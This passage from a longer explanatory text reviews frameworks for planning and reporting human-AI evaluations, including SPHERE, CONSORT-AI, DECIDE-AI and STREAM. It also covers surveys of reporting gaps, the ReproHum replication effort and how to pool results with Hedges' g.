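Ma and colleagues designed SPHERE for planning an evaluation as well as describing one afterwards. It has five questions, divided into eight categories and 18 aspects:

- What is under evaluation? The categories are the component (model or whole system) and the design goal (effectiveness, efficiency or satisfaction).
- How do researchers evaluate it? They give the scope (intrinsic or extrinsic) and the method (quantitative or qualitative).
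- Who takes part? Human evaluators can be experts or intended users. Automated ones can be static, which compare output with a fixed answer, or generative, meaning model judges.
- How long does it take? The time scale is immediate, short-term or long-term.
- How do researchers validate the evaluation? They describe checks on reliability and validity.

Nine authors derived the card from their own knowledge through affinity diagramming. Each listed the aspects and theories that mattered most in their own area. Together they grouped these into themes, kept the most important ones and arranged them under who, what, when and how. They then revised the card after trying it on two systems, LearnLM-Tutor and AngleKindling. Some categories come from older work. For example, the design goals follow ISO's definition of usability. The authors had a median of four years' experience in the field, but the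 choice of categories rests on one team's judgement.

### A completed card

AngleKindling, the tool that suggests story angles to journalists, uses GPT-3 to find the main points of a press release and propose angles on it. It also shows related *New York Times* articles. In shortened form, its card contains this:

- What: the whole system, tested for effectiveness (angles worth pursuing), efficiency (mental demand) and satisfaction (helpfulness).
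- How: an extrinsic, within-subjects comparison with INJECT, an existing tool for journalists, using seven-point ratings and interviews.
- Who: 12 professional journalists in the US, who are both experts and intended users.
- How long: short-term, in sessions of up to 60 minutes, with 15 minutes on each tool.
- Validation: the researchers varied the order of the tools and press releases, for validity. There is no mention of reliability.

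The card records no reliability check and no use of the tool beyond a single short session. Ma and colleagues suggest a longer study of how journalists would fit the tool into their work and whether it would change the stories they write.

The card also shows that every number in the study came from the journalists' own ratings, but only in its full version. Ma and colleagues' short version describes effectiveness as "how many pursuable angles were generated", which a reader could mistake for a count of output. In the full version, it is a rating on a seven-point scale.

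"Validity" is also ambiguous. Varying the order of the tools protects internal validity, but it does not establish construct validity, meaning that the ratings measure how good the angles were. Researchers can fill in that line of the card with either kind of check.

The most serious omission from SPHERE's 18 aspects is what the system is compared with. This card names INJECT because Ma and colleagues chose to include it. The journalists never worked without a tool, so the study cannot measure augmentation, and nothing on the card would alert a reader to this. SPHERE also has no set place for results, model versions, funding or drop-outs. Ma and colleagues do not claim that it is exhaustive and expect researchers to add to it, and the most useful addition would be a line for the comparison.

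### The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is far more detailed than SPHERE but covers only one kind of study. Four of its five principles are the types of validity that the trials in the previous section had to protect: construct, internal, external and statistical. The fifth, "transparency, repeatability, and verification", concerns whether others can see, repeat and check the researchers' work.

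The 33 guidelines put these principles into practice. Many apply at more than one stage, but they fall roughly into three groups:

- Before the trial (12 guidelines), researchers work out how the AI might help and how it might fail, choose one main outcome, and register their plan. They define the population, eligibility rules and setting, calculate the sample size, choose any subgroups to analyse, pilot their measures, and obtain ethical approval and consent. They record people's skills and experience with AI, balance the groups on these, and keep conditions the same apart from the AI.
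- During the trial (10 guidelines), they screen participants by rules set in advance, track who uses AI and how much effort people make, and give both groups equivalent interfaces and the same scoring. They hide from assessors which group produced each result, collect evidence such as interviews and chat logs, follow written procedures for dealing with participants, monitor data quality, and link each person's records correctly.
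- After the trial (11 guidelines), they report effect sizes with confidence intervals, treat p-values as degrees of evidence, and discuss practical importance separately. They try other reasonable analyses, report harms, state where the result applies, and name the design and population in the title. They also disclose funding and conflicts of interest, share data and code, provide the figures needed to pool studies, and explain the findings to decision-makers.

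Many of these are instructions for running a trial, so the framework is partly a design guide. It is also meant to help reviewers and funders assess finished work.

Some of the advice is specific to AI. Researchers should define in advance what counts as using the assigned tool, such as using it on more than 80% of tasks. They should look for harms such as lost skills and over-reliance in both groups. They should also disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free access to the model.

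The advice on interfaces is harder to apply. One guideline calls for a control interface that looks the same but has its AI features switched off, so that researchers don't mistake a better layout for a benefit of AI. Another allows the control group to follow standard practice, as in the Oxford trial. The first design isolates the effect of the AI, while the second shows whether people would gain by switching to it, so a researcher has to choose one and explain why.

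The transparency principle has four levels:

1. Disclosure: researchers state whether they followed each open-science practice, such as registering a plan, and how.
2. Sharing: they put the data, code and materials where other people can use them.
3. Verification: an independent party confirms, for example, that the code produces the published results and that the plan dates from before data collection.
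4. Repeatability: other people rerun the same analysis, try different analyses of the same data, or repeat the study with new participants.

Under the guidelines, researchers should make stronger causal claims only as more of this checking is done. The three checks at the fourth level can produce different results. In a large project that reanalysed studies from the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. Researchers may also be unable to repeat a trial of AI with new participants if the developer has withdrawn the model.

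The researchers who developed the framework acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that following its guidelines improves research. The framework draws on established standards from several fields, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested some of the candidate guidelines, which the researchers then selected and revised. They also resist a lighter version, arguing that strength in one kind of validity cannot make up for weakness in another. That is true of a trial's conclusions but less so of its reporting. Romero-Severson and colleagues' study of ten laboratory employees was too small to pass the statistical threshold, but a study of that size can still disclose its methods in full.

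### A properly limited claim

The guidelines include a sentence template for stating a result. The researcher fills in the population and task, the AI access people were assigned, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison, the study period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence.

Take the invented experiment in which 200 office workers wrote a letter of complaint, half of them with an AI assistant. The result could read:

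*Among office workers writing one letter of complaint, assignment to the AI assistant caused an estimated rise of 6 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 2 to 10) in the letter's score, compared with writing unaided, over a single session. Claims about other documents, other workers or later versions of the assistant require more evidence.*

A headline such as "AI makes people better writers" omits nearly all of this. It also changes the outcome, since the experiment scored letters and did not test whether anyone's writing had improved. The two can differ, as they did for the Turkish maths students, who did better work with a chatbot and then worse without it. The word "assignment" also matters because some of the workers may have ignored the assistant.

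The template makes an exaggerated claim easier to spot but does not test whether the result is sound. The sentence would look just as careful if the markers had simply rewarded longer letters. The template also suits only randomised comparisons of people with different access to AI, so Microsoft's comparison of MAI-DxO with physicians does not fit.

### What clinical frameworks cover

Medical researchers have had standard checklists for trials since the 1990s, and in 2020 they published additions for AI. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* presents SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items for protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items for reports of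 finished trials.

Both came out of the same process, which was much broader than SPHERE's. The organisers drew up 29 possible items from published work and expert advice, then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. The respondents, 103 in the first round and 91 in the second, included doctors, statisticians, regulators, journal editors and patients. Thirty-one of them met for two days and kept the items that at least 80% supported. Another step had 34 people try out the wording.

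Three items in each checklist deal directly with the human's part:

- who the intended users are, such as doctors or patients;
- whether people handle the data that goes into the AI, and what expertise they need;
- how the AI's output contributes to decisions.

For the second item, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues give the example of a doctor who chooses which clips from a colonoscopy video the AI will analyse. If the AI then misses a growth, readers need to know whether the doctor followed the instructions for choosing clips. Their example for the third is an AI that estimates the probability of skin cancer. The report should state what doctors did with that estimate, such as removing a mole if the probability was above 80%.

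SPIRIT-AI covers what researchers plan for a trial, while a CONSORT-AI report should also mention where decisions departed from that plan. A reader who compares the plan with the report could find, for instance, that doctors who were supposed to read each scan before seeing the AI's answer had looked at the answer first.

Neither checklist has an item for how often users follow right and wrong advice, so a trial can comply without measuring reliance. In the X-ray example, a complete report would explain that the radiologist saw the AI's answers on her second reading and made the final decision, but it could leave out that she followed the AI in 30 of their 44 disagreements.

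Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* that the two checklists help researchers describe a single trial but do not give them common categories for comparing trials. Two reviewers and six language models tried to classify 15 trials from their entries in a public registry. Both had difficulty determining whether people made a judgement before or after seeing the AI's output, and how far people oversaw the AI. The models expressed uncertainty less often than the reviewers did. The team chose some trials because they expected them to be difficult. They also did not read linked publications, so the study shows a problem with registry entries more than with full trial reports.

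DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is for an earlier stage, when doctors first use an AI system with real patients on a small scale. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Its Delphi survey included contributions from 151 experts in 18 countries. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, covers the intended users, how the system will fit into care, and the "human factors" that researchers evaluated, meaning how people work with the system.

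DECIDE-AI gives users a larger role than the other two clinical checklists. According to HealthManagement.org's *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, researchers should treat users as study participants, so a report describes the doctors as well as the patients. But a comparison group is optional, and without one a study cannot measure augmentation. DECIDE-AI leaves out users' trust in the AI because medicine has no generally accepted way to measure it. That omission is reasonable, given how many different trust questionnaires researchers use.

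The clinical checklists CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI add items to CONSORT 2010 and SPIRIT 2013, general checklists that were both updated in 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* added seven items to the general checklist for trial reports, revised three, deleted one and created a section on open science. No revised edition of either AI checklist seems to have appeared by late 2026, so researchers can use the AI items with the new checklists but have to match them up themselves.

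### Frameworks for language research and model reports

Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz published the Human Evaluation Datasheet in 2022 for experiments in which people evaluate computer-generated language. Researchers use it to record the system, the sample of outputs, the evaluators, the experimental design, each quality the evaluators judged, and any ethical issues. They also state how many evaluators took part, how the evaluators were recruited and trained, and whether any of the researchers were evaluators themselves. A third version appeared in December 2024.

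The datasheet's main strength is the detail it requires about each quality evaluated. A paper might report that people rated texts for "fluency", which could mean grammar, ease of reading or a natural style. On the datasheet, researchers give the definition, the exact question that evaluators saw, the rating scale and the level of agreement. A completed datasheet would have shown whether AngleKindling's "pursuable angles" were a count or a rating. The datasheet covers much less of what people do while using a system, because it was developed from studies in which people mostly read and rated finished texts.

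STREAM focuses on the model. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat under study, how testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, a baseline for comparison, and what the developer concluded. People appear mainly as graders or as a human baseline, a group that takes the same test so readers can compare its scores with the model's. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or none. The total measures only how complete the report is, not how good the evaluation is.

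Its advice on uplift studies is provisional and comes from interviews with people who have run them. It asks researchers to explain how they designed the task, what they meant by a "novice", how they recruited participants, and what a study of that size can show. It also asks them to report any training in using AI, what they did to stop the control group using it, and whether the model's safeguards were switched on. Safeguards matter because if people with AI did no better than people without it, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or its safeguards may have blocked the answers.

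Because full disclosure could be dangerous in this field, STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous details if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Version 1 of STREAM was still current in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with it.

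| Framework | Purpose | Stage | Items on users | Items on interaction | Items on validation | How developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPHERE | Describe any human-AI evaluation | Planning and reporting | Experts or intended users | None specific | Reliability and validity | Nine authors sorted their own ideas |
| 2026 trial guidelines | Improve randomised trials of AI | Planning to publication | Population, skills, experience with AI | Actual use, effort, chat logs | Four types of validity, plus outside checks | Synthesis of standards from several fields |
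| SPIRIT-AI | Describe a planned clinical trial | Before the trial | Intended users, expertise needed | Planned handling of input and output | Existing evidence, plans to analyse AI errors | Delphi survey, meeting and pilot |
| CONSORT-AI | Report a clinical trial | After the trial | Intended users, expertise needed | How output affected decisions | Analysis of AI errors | Same process as SPIRIT-AI |
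| DECIDE-AI | Report early clinical use | Before large trials | Users count as participants | Human factors, fit with care | Safety; comparison group optional | Delphi survey with 151 experts |
| Human Evaluation Datasheet | Record how people evaluated language | Planning and reporting | Number, type, recruitment, training | Little | Definitions, agreement, quality checks | Built on reviews of published evaluations |
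| STREAM | Report tests of dangerous abilities | Model release | Graders and human baselines | Provisional advice only | Grader agreement, uncertainty, baselines | Authors' drafts, comments from 23 experts |

### Whether cards become paperwork

Researchers under pressure may fill in a card just to get it done. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite a 2022 study by Heger and colleagues of datasheets, an earlier scheme for documenting AI training data. Many of the practitioners interviewed for that study thought documentation took time from more important work, and some wrote as little as they could. The interviews were about datasets, so they are indirect evidence about evaluation cards, but people who evaluate AI often have similar deadlines.

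The number of frameworks adds to the burden. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* counted 27 for AI in health research alone between 2020 and 2025. Mese and colleagues (2026) have since added REFINE, a checklist for medical studies of language models and similar systems.

Experience in medicine is more encouraging. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues credit the original CONSORT checklist, published in 1996, with substantially improving trial reports. But medical journals around the world endorsed CONSORT, which gave researchers a reason to take it seriously. CONSORT-AI has had less support, with only 3 of the 52 journals covered by *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* endorsing or requiring it. A voluntary card for human-AI evaluations may well have less effect than CONSORT did.

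Specific wording can also make empty answers harder to give. STREAM's designers chose specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, over vague ones, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed. They also had five people score two real reports with a draft, then clarified the criteria. SPHERE's item on validity is vaguer, since a researcher can fill it in with the single word "counterbalancing". For AngleKindling, it would have been more useful to ask how the researchers knew that a higher rating meant a better story angle.

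## Checking reporting frameworks and studies against published work

A reporting framework can look sensible and still fail when people apply it to real papers. There are three separate things to check:

- Whether the framework can describe existing papers. Several people fill it in for the same studies and compare their answers.
- Whether using it improves plans or reports. Some researchers work with it and others without it, and someone compares what they produce.
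- Whether another team can repeat a published study from its report. The surest way to find out is to try.

A framework can pass one of these checks and fail another. A card might categorize every paper without improving any of them, and a paper with a completed card might still leave out the instructions that participants read. Researchers have mostly done the first check, which only requires reading published papers.

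### SPHERE applied to 39 papers

Ma and colleagues applied their card to papers from January 2022 to September 2024. They searched CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and the main language-processing conferences for titles and abstracts that mentioned systems, large language models, and humans or users. They filtered the results with help from a language model, then checked by hand that each remaining paper introduced a new system. That left 21 papers on human-computer interaction and 18 on language processing. They then marked which of the card's 18 aspects each paper's evaluation included.

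| What the evaluation included | Papers |
|---|---|
| An extrinsic test, human-computer interaction | 20 of 21 |
| An extrinsic test, language processing | 10 of 18 |
| Domain experts, in language-processing papers that tested with users | 3 of 13 |
| Use of the system in everyday life | 2 of 39 |
| More than 30 participants | 5 of 39 |
| A check that survey questions agreed with one another | 1 of 39 |

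If both fields used extrinsic tests equally often, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Fewer than half of the 39 papers used both intrinsic and extrinsic tests and reported both quantitative results and qualitative evidence such as interviews.

The number of participants is the most worrying count. The other 34 papers had 30 people or fewer, and some had none. A study that splits 30 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only very large effects. Small studies are more useful when each person tries both versions being compared, or when the aim is to find flaws in a design.

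The survey included only papers that presented a new system and evaluated it in some way. It therefore cannot show how many systems were never evaluated, and it leaves out experiments with existing chatbots, such as the study of people answering exam questions with GPT-4o. Its counts mostly describe how builders test their own systems. Ma and colleagues also counted a check on reliability or validity only if the paper explicitly mentioned it, so the counts leave out any checks that teams ran but did not report.

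There is little evidence that different readers would fill in the card the same way, because the coders' agreement of 0.69 comes from only two papers and the coders had helped to design the card. Weak evidence hardly matters for the number of participants, which anyone can look up, but deciding whether a test is extrinsic takes judgement, and the main difference between the two fields depends on that decision. A stronger test would have outsiders independently complete cards for the same 20 or 30 papers.

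### Two authors and two students

Ma and colleagues also ran two small case studies to see whether the card helps people. In one, two lead authors whose papers were in the survey said how they would improve their own evaluations, then filled in a card for their paper and answered again. The second time, both suggested a long-term trial of their system in everyday use, and one also suggested statistical tests for repeated runs of the model.

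In the other, two doctoral students each read a paper from outside their own field and wrote a plan for repeating its evaluation. They then received the paper's card and revised the plan. One student's first plan covered the user study but missed the automatic evaluation and a case study, which the revised plan added. The papers' original authors assessed both versions of the plans, and Ma and colleagues report that the revised ones were more detailed and accurate.

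At least one trained reader overlooked most of the parts of an evaluation when working from the paper alone and found them with the card, but samples this small can't show how often that happens. If the card helped only half of all researchers, it would still help both researchers in a sample of two a quarter of the time.

A second attempt may also be better because people have had longer to think. Nobody in either case study revised a plan without the card, so the effect of the card can't be separated from the effect of extra time. Nobody carried out the plans either, so it is unknown whether a better plan would have led to a closer replication. Ma and colleagues call for larger, quantitative tests. One option would be to have 40 students plan a replication of a paper and then revise their plans, with a random half given the card for the revision. Assessors who did not know who had the card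 could then compare each plan with what the original researchers did.

### Surveys of AI-assisted decisions

Other surveys help show whether the gaps in those 39 papers are typical. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help, mostly from conferences between 2018 and 2021. They report over 100 papers in their abstract but over 80 in the description of their method. One author extracted the details of each study, and the team then grouped them.

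Their main concern is that researchers often chose which decisions to study because a dataset already existed. Records of US defendants are easy to obtain, so many experiments asked people to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again, while few looked at hiring, where data are scarce. Another common task was to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a threshold that inflation has made outdated.

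Judges, doctors or loan officers would normally do many of these tasks, but experts seldom took part. In 11 papers, the researchers wrote the AI's output themselves instead of using a real AI. That gives them full control over when the output is wrong, but the invented mistakes may not resemble a real model's. The more recent review of experiments on reliance found much the same.

Lai and colleagues also distinguish tasks by where the right answer comes from. Human judgement defines the right answer when the task is to say whether a photo contains a horse, so an AI can add little beyond catching careless mistakes. Whether a borrower will repay a loan depends on later events, and an AI may find patterns that people miss. Results from the first kind of task are therefore weak evidence about the second. Researchers rarely explained why they had chosen one kind or the other, or how far their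 results should apply.

### Surveys of explainable AI

Explainable AI gives reasons for its output, for example by shading the part of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals assessed such explanations. Most studies had no more than ten participants. In 24 studies, the professionals gave opinions or did another substitute task instead of deciding on a patient's case. Sixteen studies did not compare the explanations with anything, 29 reported no statistical test, and none had registered a plan in advance. Even so, 21 reported a positive effect and 14 a mixed one.

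Babakov and colleagues' counts don't support their reasonable suspicion that studies without a comparison overestimate the benefit. Of the studies with no comparison, 47% reported a positive effect, against 50% of those that compared professionals with and without the AI's help. The highest rate, 78%, was among studies that compared the researchers' own method with existing ones. Studies without statistical tests reported a positive effect slightly more often than those with them (54% against 46%), but with so few papers the difference could easily be due to chance.

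*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 user studies of a wider range of systems, including fitness apps and games. Every system offered explanations, but only 26 studies measured how useful or satisfying users found them. A study could therefore find that people liked a system without establishing whether the explanations contributed. Four of the 28 questionnaires on trust had been at least partly validated, as had one of the 15 on satisfaction with explanations.

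Mangold and colleagues included only papers containing "cognitive load", "trust" or "engagement", which helps explain why researchers in the sample measured trust far more often than most other qualities. They also excluded papers whose methods were too unclear to follow, so the remaining 65 probably make reporting look better than it is.

### Which gaps recur

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did a larger survey of studies in which people rate AI-written text. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, they checked 284 language-processing papers from 2024 and 2025 against 20 reporting criteria. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, since not all the criteria apply to every study. Only about half of the papers included guidelines for the raters or explained why they had chosen the qualities to rate, and very few used a power calculation to set the sample size.

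Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however brief, so they would have found more gaps with a stricter standard. In a check of five papers, their coders agreed with the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, but kappa was only 0.51, so the proportions are best read as approximate.

| Survey | Papers | Years | Who took part | A gap in the measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 39 | 2022–2024 | Over 30 people in 5 papers | 8 of 25 papers that quantified effects in use had only users' ratings |
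| Lai and colleagues | Over 80 | Mostly 2018–2021 | Seldom experts | Little justification for the choice of task |
| Babakov and colleagues | 42 | 2018–2023 | Medical professionals, mostly ten or fewer | 24 had no decision about a patient's case |
| Mangold and colleagues | 65 | 2016–2023 | Only lay users in 31 papers | 4 of 28 trust questionnaires at least partly validated |
| Mei and colleagues | 284 | 2024–2025 | Raters of long texts | About half gave raters guidelines |

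Small samples, reliance on opinions, poorly tested questionnaires and missing details are each reported in more than one survey. Since the surveys chose their papers in different ways, these findings are unlikely to result from a quirk in one survey's search. But the surveys are not fully independent. Ehud Reiter, a specialist in language generation, co-wrote both SPHERE and the medical survey, and people who share a view of good practice may look for the same faults.

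How often experts take part depends much more on which studies are sampled. Experts were rare in the experiments on AI-assisted decisions, appeared in 31 of Mangold and colleagues' 65 studies, and took part in all of the medical studies, because Babakov and colleagues included only studies with experts. Someone who read only one of these surveys could conclude that experts are nearly always missing or always present. The frequency of extrinsic tests also depends on the sample, and was much higher in human-computer interaction than in language processing.

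### Medical trials and model reports

Auditors of medical trials can use a fixed checklist, CONSORT-AI. Woolley and colleagues summarise several reviews that used it. In one, Plana and colleagues found that none of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in healthcare met the checklist in full. Many lacked an analysis of the AI's errors or did not say whether other people could obtain the algorithm. A review of trials in eye medicine also found none that reported every item. A later review of cancer trials found that reports still omitted details such as the algorithm's version and how poor-quality data were handled.

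"None complied in full" is a harsh way to score, because a trial that omits one item fails just as a trial that omits ten does. The figure therefore does not show how much information was missing. The specific omissions are more informative. A hospital needs to know the AI system's version to tell whether the trial tested the product it is about to buy, and it needs an analysis of errors to tell which mistakes its doctors will have to catch.

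These audits measure adherence to the checklist but do not test whether it improves reports. Many of the trials began or finished before CONSORT-AI existed, so their authors could not have followed it. Researchers could test its effect by comparing journals that require it with similar journals that do not, before and after the requirement took effect, but this is difficult for now because few journals require it.

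Developers' reports on dangerous abilities have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. Each developer included several of the details STREAM recommends, but many appeared in one report and not another, and a few appeared in none. Developers could probably publish any detail that another developer has already published, so copying one another's best practice would be an easy improvement.

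The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* had been tested less than SPHERE when they appeared in 2026, since nobody had piloted them. The paper recommends expert review and pilot tests before anyone uses the guidelines to design studies or set policy. As a first step, two people could independently score a few published trials against them, which would take little effort and show which guidelines are too vague to apply.

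### Human baselines

A developer's claim that a model outperforms people depends on how well the people in the comparison did. Their score, the human baseline, is also the human-alone result in any calculation of synergy. If those people were rushed, poorly paid or new to the task, both the model and a person working with it look better than they should.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, turned advice from measurement theory into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They have published their data, so other researchers can check how they scored each study. As with SPHERE, applying the checklist to old studies shows that it can identify omissions, but not that using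 it will produce better baselines.

*HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline. A score appears in 47 of those 49, but only one gives a time limit and only one gives the screen resolution. Such details can decide the result. Someone who has ten seconds to find a small sign in a photo on a laptop may fail, but would succeed with two minutes and a large monitor. A reader who sees only "humans: 70%" cannot tell whether the figure reflects the limits of human sight or of the test.

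### Reproduction, robustness and replication

"Reproducible" has several meanings, and the 2026 trial guidelines distinguish three of them. The examples here use the invented experiment in which an AI assistant raised the scores of office workers' letters by 6 points.

| | Data | Analysis | With the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same | Same | Rerun the original code on the original scores and see whether it gives 6 points |
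| Robustness | Same | Different but reasonable | Leave out unfinished letters, or adjust for writing experience, and see whether the benefit remains |
| Replication | New | Same question | Recruit another 200 workers and repeat the experiment |

A failure means something different in each case. If the code does not give 6 points, the code or the paper contains a mistake, or some information is missing. If the benefit disappears under another reasonable analysis, the conclusion depended on the researchers' choice of analysis. For example, a reanalysis did not find the synergy first reported on law-school questions. If new workers do not benefit, the first result may have been luck, the workers may differ, or the assistant may have changed.

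Evidence from other fields suggests that all three kinds of failure are common. According to research cited in the guidelines, about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code contain significant coding errors. In the social and behavioural sciences, about half of published claims hold up when tested with new data, and the effects are typically less than half as large as the original ones. The three kinds of success are almost unrelated, so code that runs perfectly is hardly any evidence that a result will hold for new people.

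When an effect is smaller than the original study reported, a replication needs more people to detect it, about four times as many if the effect is half as large. A small replication that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence against the original.

Language researchers often use the words differently. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a definition by Cohen and colleagues in which "replicability" means being able to repeat the procedure and "reproducibility" means getting the same result. They divide the result into a value, a finding and a conclusion. Suppose a repeat of the letter experiment gives averages of 66 and 61 instead of 68 and 62. The values differ, but the finding that the AI group scored higher and the conclusion that the assistant helps are the same. A paper that reports a "successful reproduction" should specify which of the three was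 reproduced.

### ReproHum's attempt to repeat human evaluations

In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries repeat studies that used people to evaluate language systems. The organisers wanted to learn what makes such studies repeatable, for example whether using more raters or training them helps. They planned to have more than one team repeat each study, because earlier work had shown that two repeats of the same study can give very different results.

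In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe their trouble finding studies to repeat. They started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and were left with a handful.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search for "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 |
| Authors replied to requests for details | 45 |
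| Authors supplied enough to continue | 20 |
| All the necessary details for at least one experiment | 15 |

Belz and colleagues first narrowed the set of papers partly for convenience, leaving out papers that only discussed human evaluation, long-term studies, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, and any that would cost more than about $2,000 in payments to raters. They lost more papers later because of how researchers keep and share information. Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers contained enough public detail to repeat the study. In 59 papers the number of participants was unclear, and in 37 it was unclear what kind of people they were.

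Nobody replied about 71 papers, even after reminders. When researchers replied but could not help, the most common reason was that they had left their posts, usually graduate student positions, and nobody had kept the files. Some companies could not share material for business reasons. Only 15 of the 116 papers (13%) had an experiment with all the details the organisers needed.

The organisers chose six experiments from these papers. While preparing to repeat them, they found errors or flaws in five, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable. They kept the examples anonymous to protect the authors' reputations, so readers cannot judge how bad the flaws were. Six experiments are also too few to estimate how common such flaws are. But these six were among the best documented in the sample, and there is no obvious reason to expect fewer mistakes in studies whose authors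 had lost the files.

Repeating the flawed experiments exactly would have reproduced their mistakes, so the organisers decided to correct and standardise each study, have two laboratories run the new version, and compare those two results with each other. This shows whether the corrected evaluation gives consistent results, but because the experiment has changed, it no longer directly tests whether the original paper was right.

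Individual repeats show that a study can be repeated successfully with enough help. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a study in which people checked a tool for finding errors in machine translation. The team covered only English to German because they could not find skilled raters for the Chinese part. Although the original paper described its method precisely, they ran into difficulties and needed strong support from its authors to finish. Their results generally agreed with the original conclusions, but some ratings differed significantly. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), which repeated a study of computer-written explanations for fact-checks, also supported the original's main conclusions. Both original studies had authors who could still supply what was missing, so they are not a fair sample for estimating how many of the 177 would hold up.

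All these repeats collected new ratings, so they count as replications under the trial guidelines. They also mostly repeated studies that were simpler than tests of a human-AI system. Of the 28 experiments that Belz and colleagues examined in detail, 26 asked people for their opinion of a finished text. To repeat a study of people using a chatbot, another team would also need the interface, the hidden instructions, the model version and the rules on what the control group could use. Such studies are probably harder to repeat, though nobody has tried on a similar scale.

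Better records would remove some of these obstacles with little effort. Belz and colleagues recommend completing the Human Evaluation Datasheet and standardising experiments. A team could also store its interface, instructions and raw ratings in a public archive on the day it submits the paper, so that they remain available after a student graduates. About half of the papers from 2024 and 2025 that Mei and colleagues examined lacked even the raters' guidelines, which suggests that such record-keeping is still far from universal.

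Language researchers are relying less on human ratings. Using an automatic filter, Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers on long generated texts using human ratings fell from 66% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, while the use of model judges appears to be rising. The problem remains, because researchers check model judges against human ratings. If nobody knows whether a new group of people would give the same ratings, a judge that agrees with the first group may only match that group's quirks.

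## What published experiments show when pooled

Most experiments on human-AI systems are too small to settle much by themselves, and other teams seldom repeat them. A meta-analysis pools many studies to get a more precise average than any one of them gives. Researchers first have to put the results on a common scale, because one experiment may count a radiologist's correct diagnoses, another may time programmers, and a third may have judges rate stories from 1 to 7.

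### A common scale

The usual choice is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

J = 1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₂) − 9]

For each group, M is the average score, n the number of people and s₁ or s₂ the standard deviation. The pooled standard deviation, s, combines s₁ and s₂. J is a small correction, needed because small samples tend to exaggerate standardised differences.

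Suppose 50 people without AI average 60 points and 50 people with it average 70, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. The difference is 10/20 = 0.5 standard deviations. Multiplying by the small-sample correction J, which is 0.992 here, gives a g of about 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 69% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for g runs from about 0.10 to 0.89. With five people per group, J would be 0.90 and g would be 0.45.

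For outcomes where lower is better, such as time or errors, researchers reverse the sign so that a positive g always means an improvement. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

One weakness of the scale is that g depends on how much the participants differ from one another. The same 10-point gain gives a g of about 1 in a uniform group with a standard deviation of 10. A gain in speed is also not necessarily worth as much as a gain in accuracy with the same g.

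### Averaging results that disagree

The simplest way to average is to assume that every study measures the same true effect, and to give the most weight to the most precise studies. That assumption is implausible here, because an AI might help radiologists a lot and novelists not at all. A random-effects model instead assumes that the true effect varies between studies, and estimates both its average and its spread. In the basic version, each result gets the weight

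1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the result's sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects. For the experiment with 50 people per group, v is about 0.04. With 200 per group it would be about 0.01, so if τ² were zero, the larger experiment would count four times as much. If τ² is 0.40, it counts only 7% more. When true effects vary widely, large trials lose most of their advantage.

Researchers call this variation heterogeneity and often report it as I², the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain. A high I² does not show how far apart the true effects are, which researchers measure with τ², the variance of those effects.

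Results from the same experiment can share errors. If researchers compare three chatbots with one control group that happens to do badly, all three chatbots will look good. Counting the three comparisons as independent experiments would make the average seem more certain than it is. A three-level model avoids this by separating chance, differences within experiments and differences between experiments.

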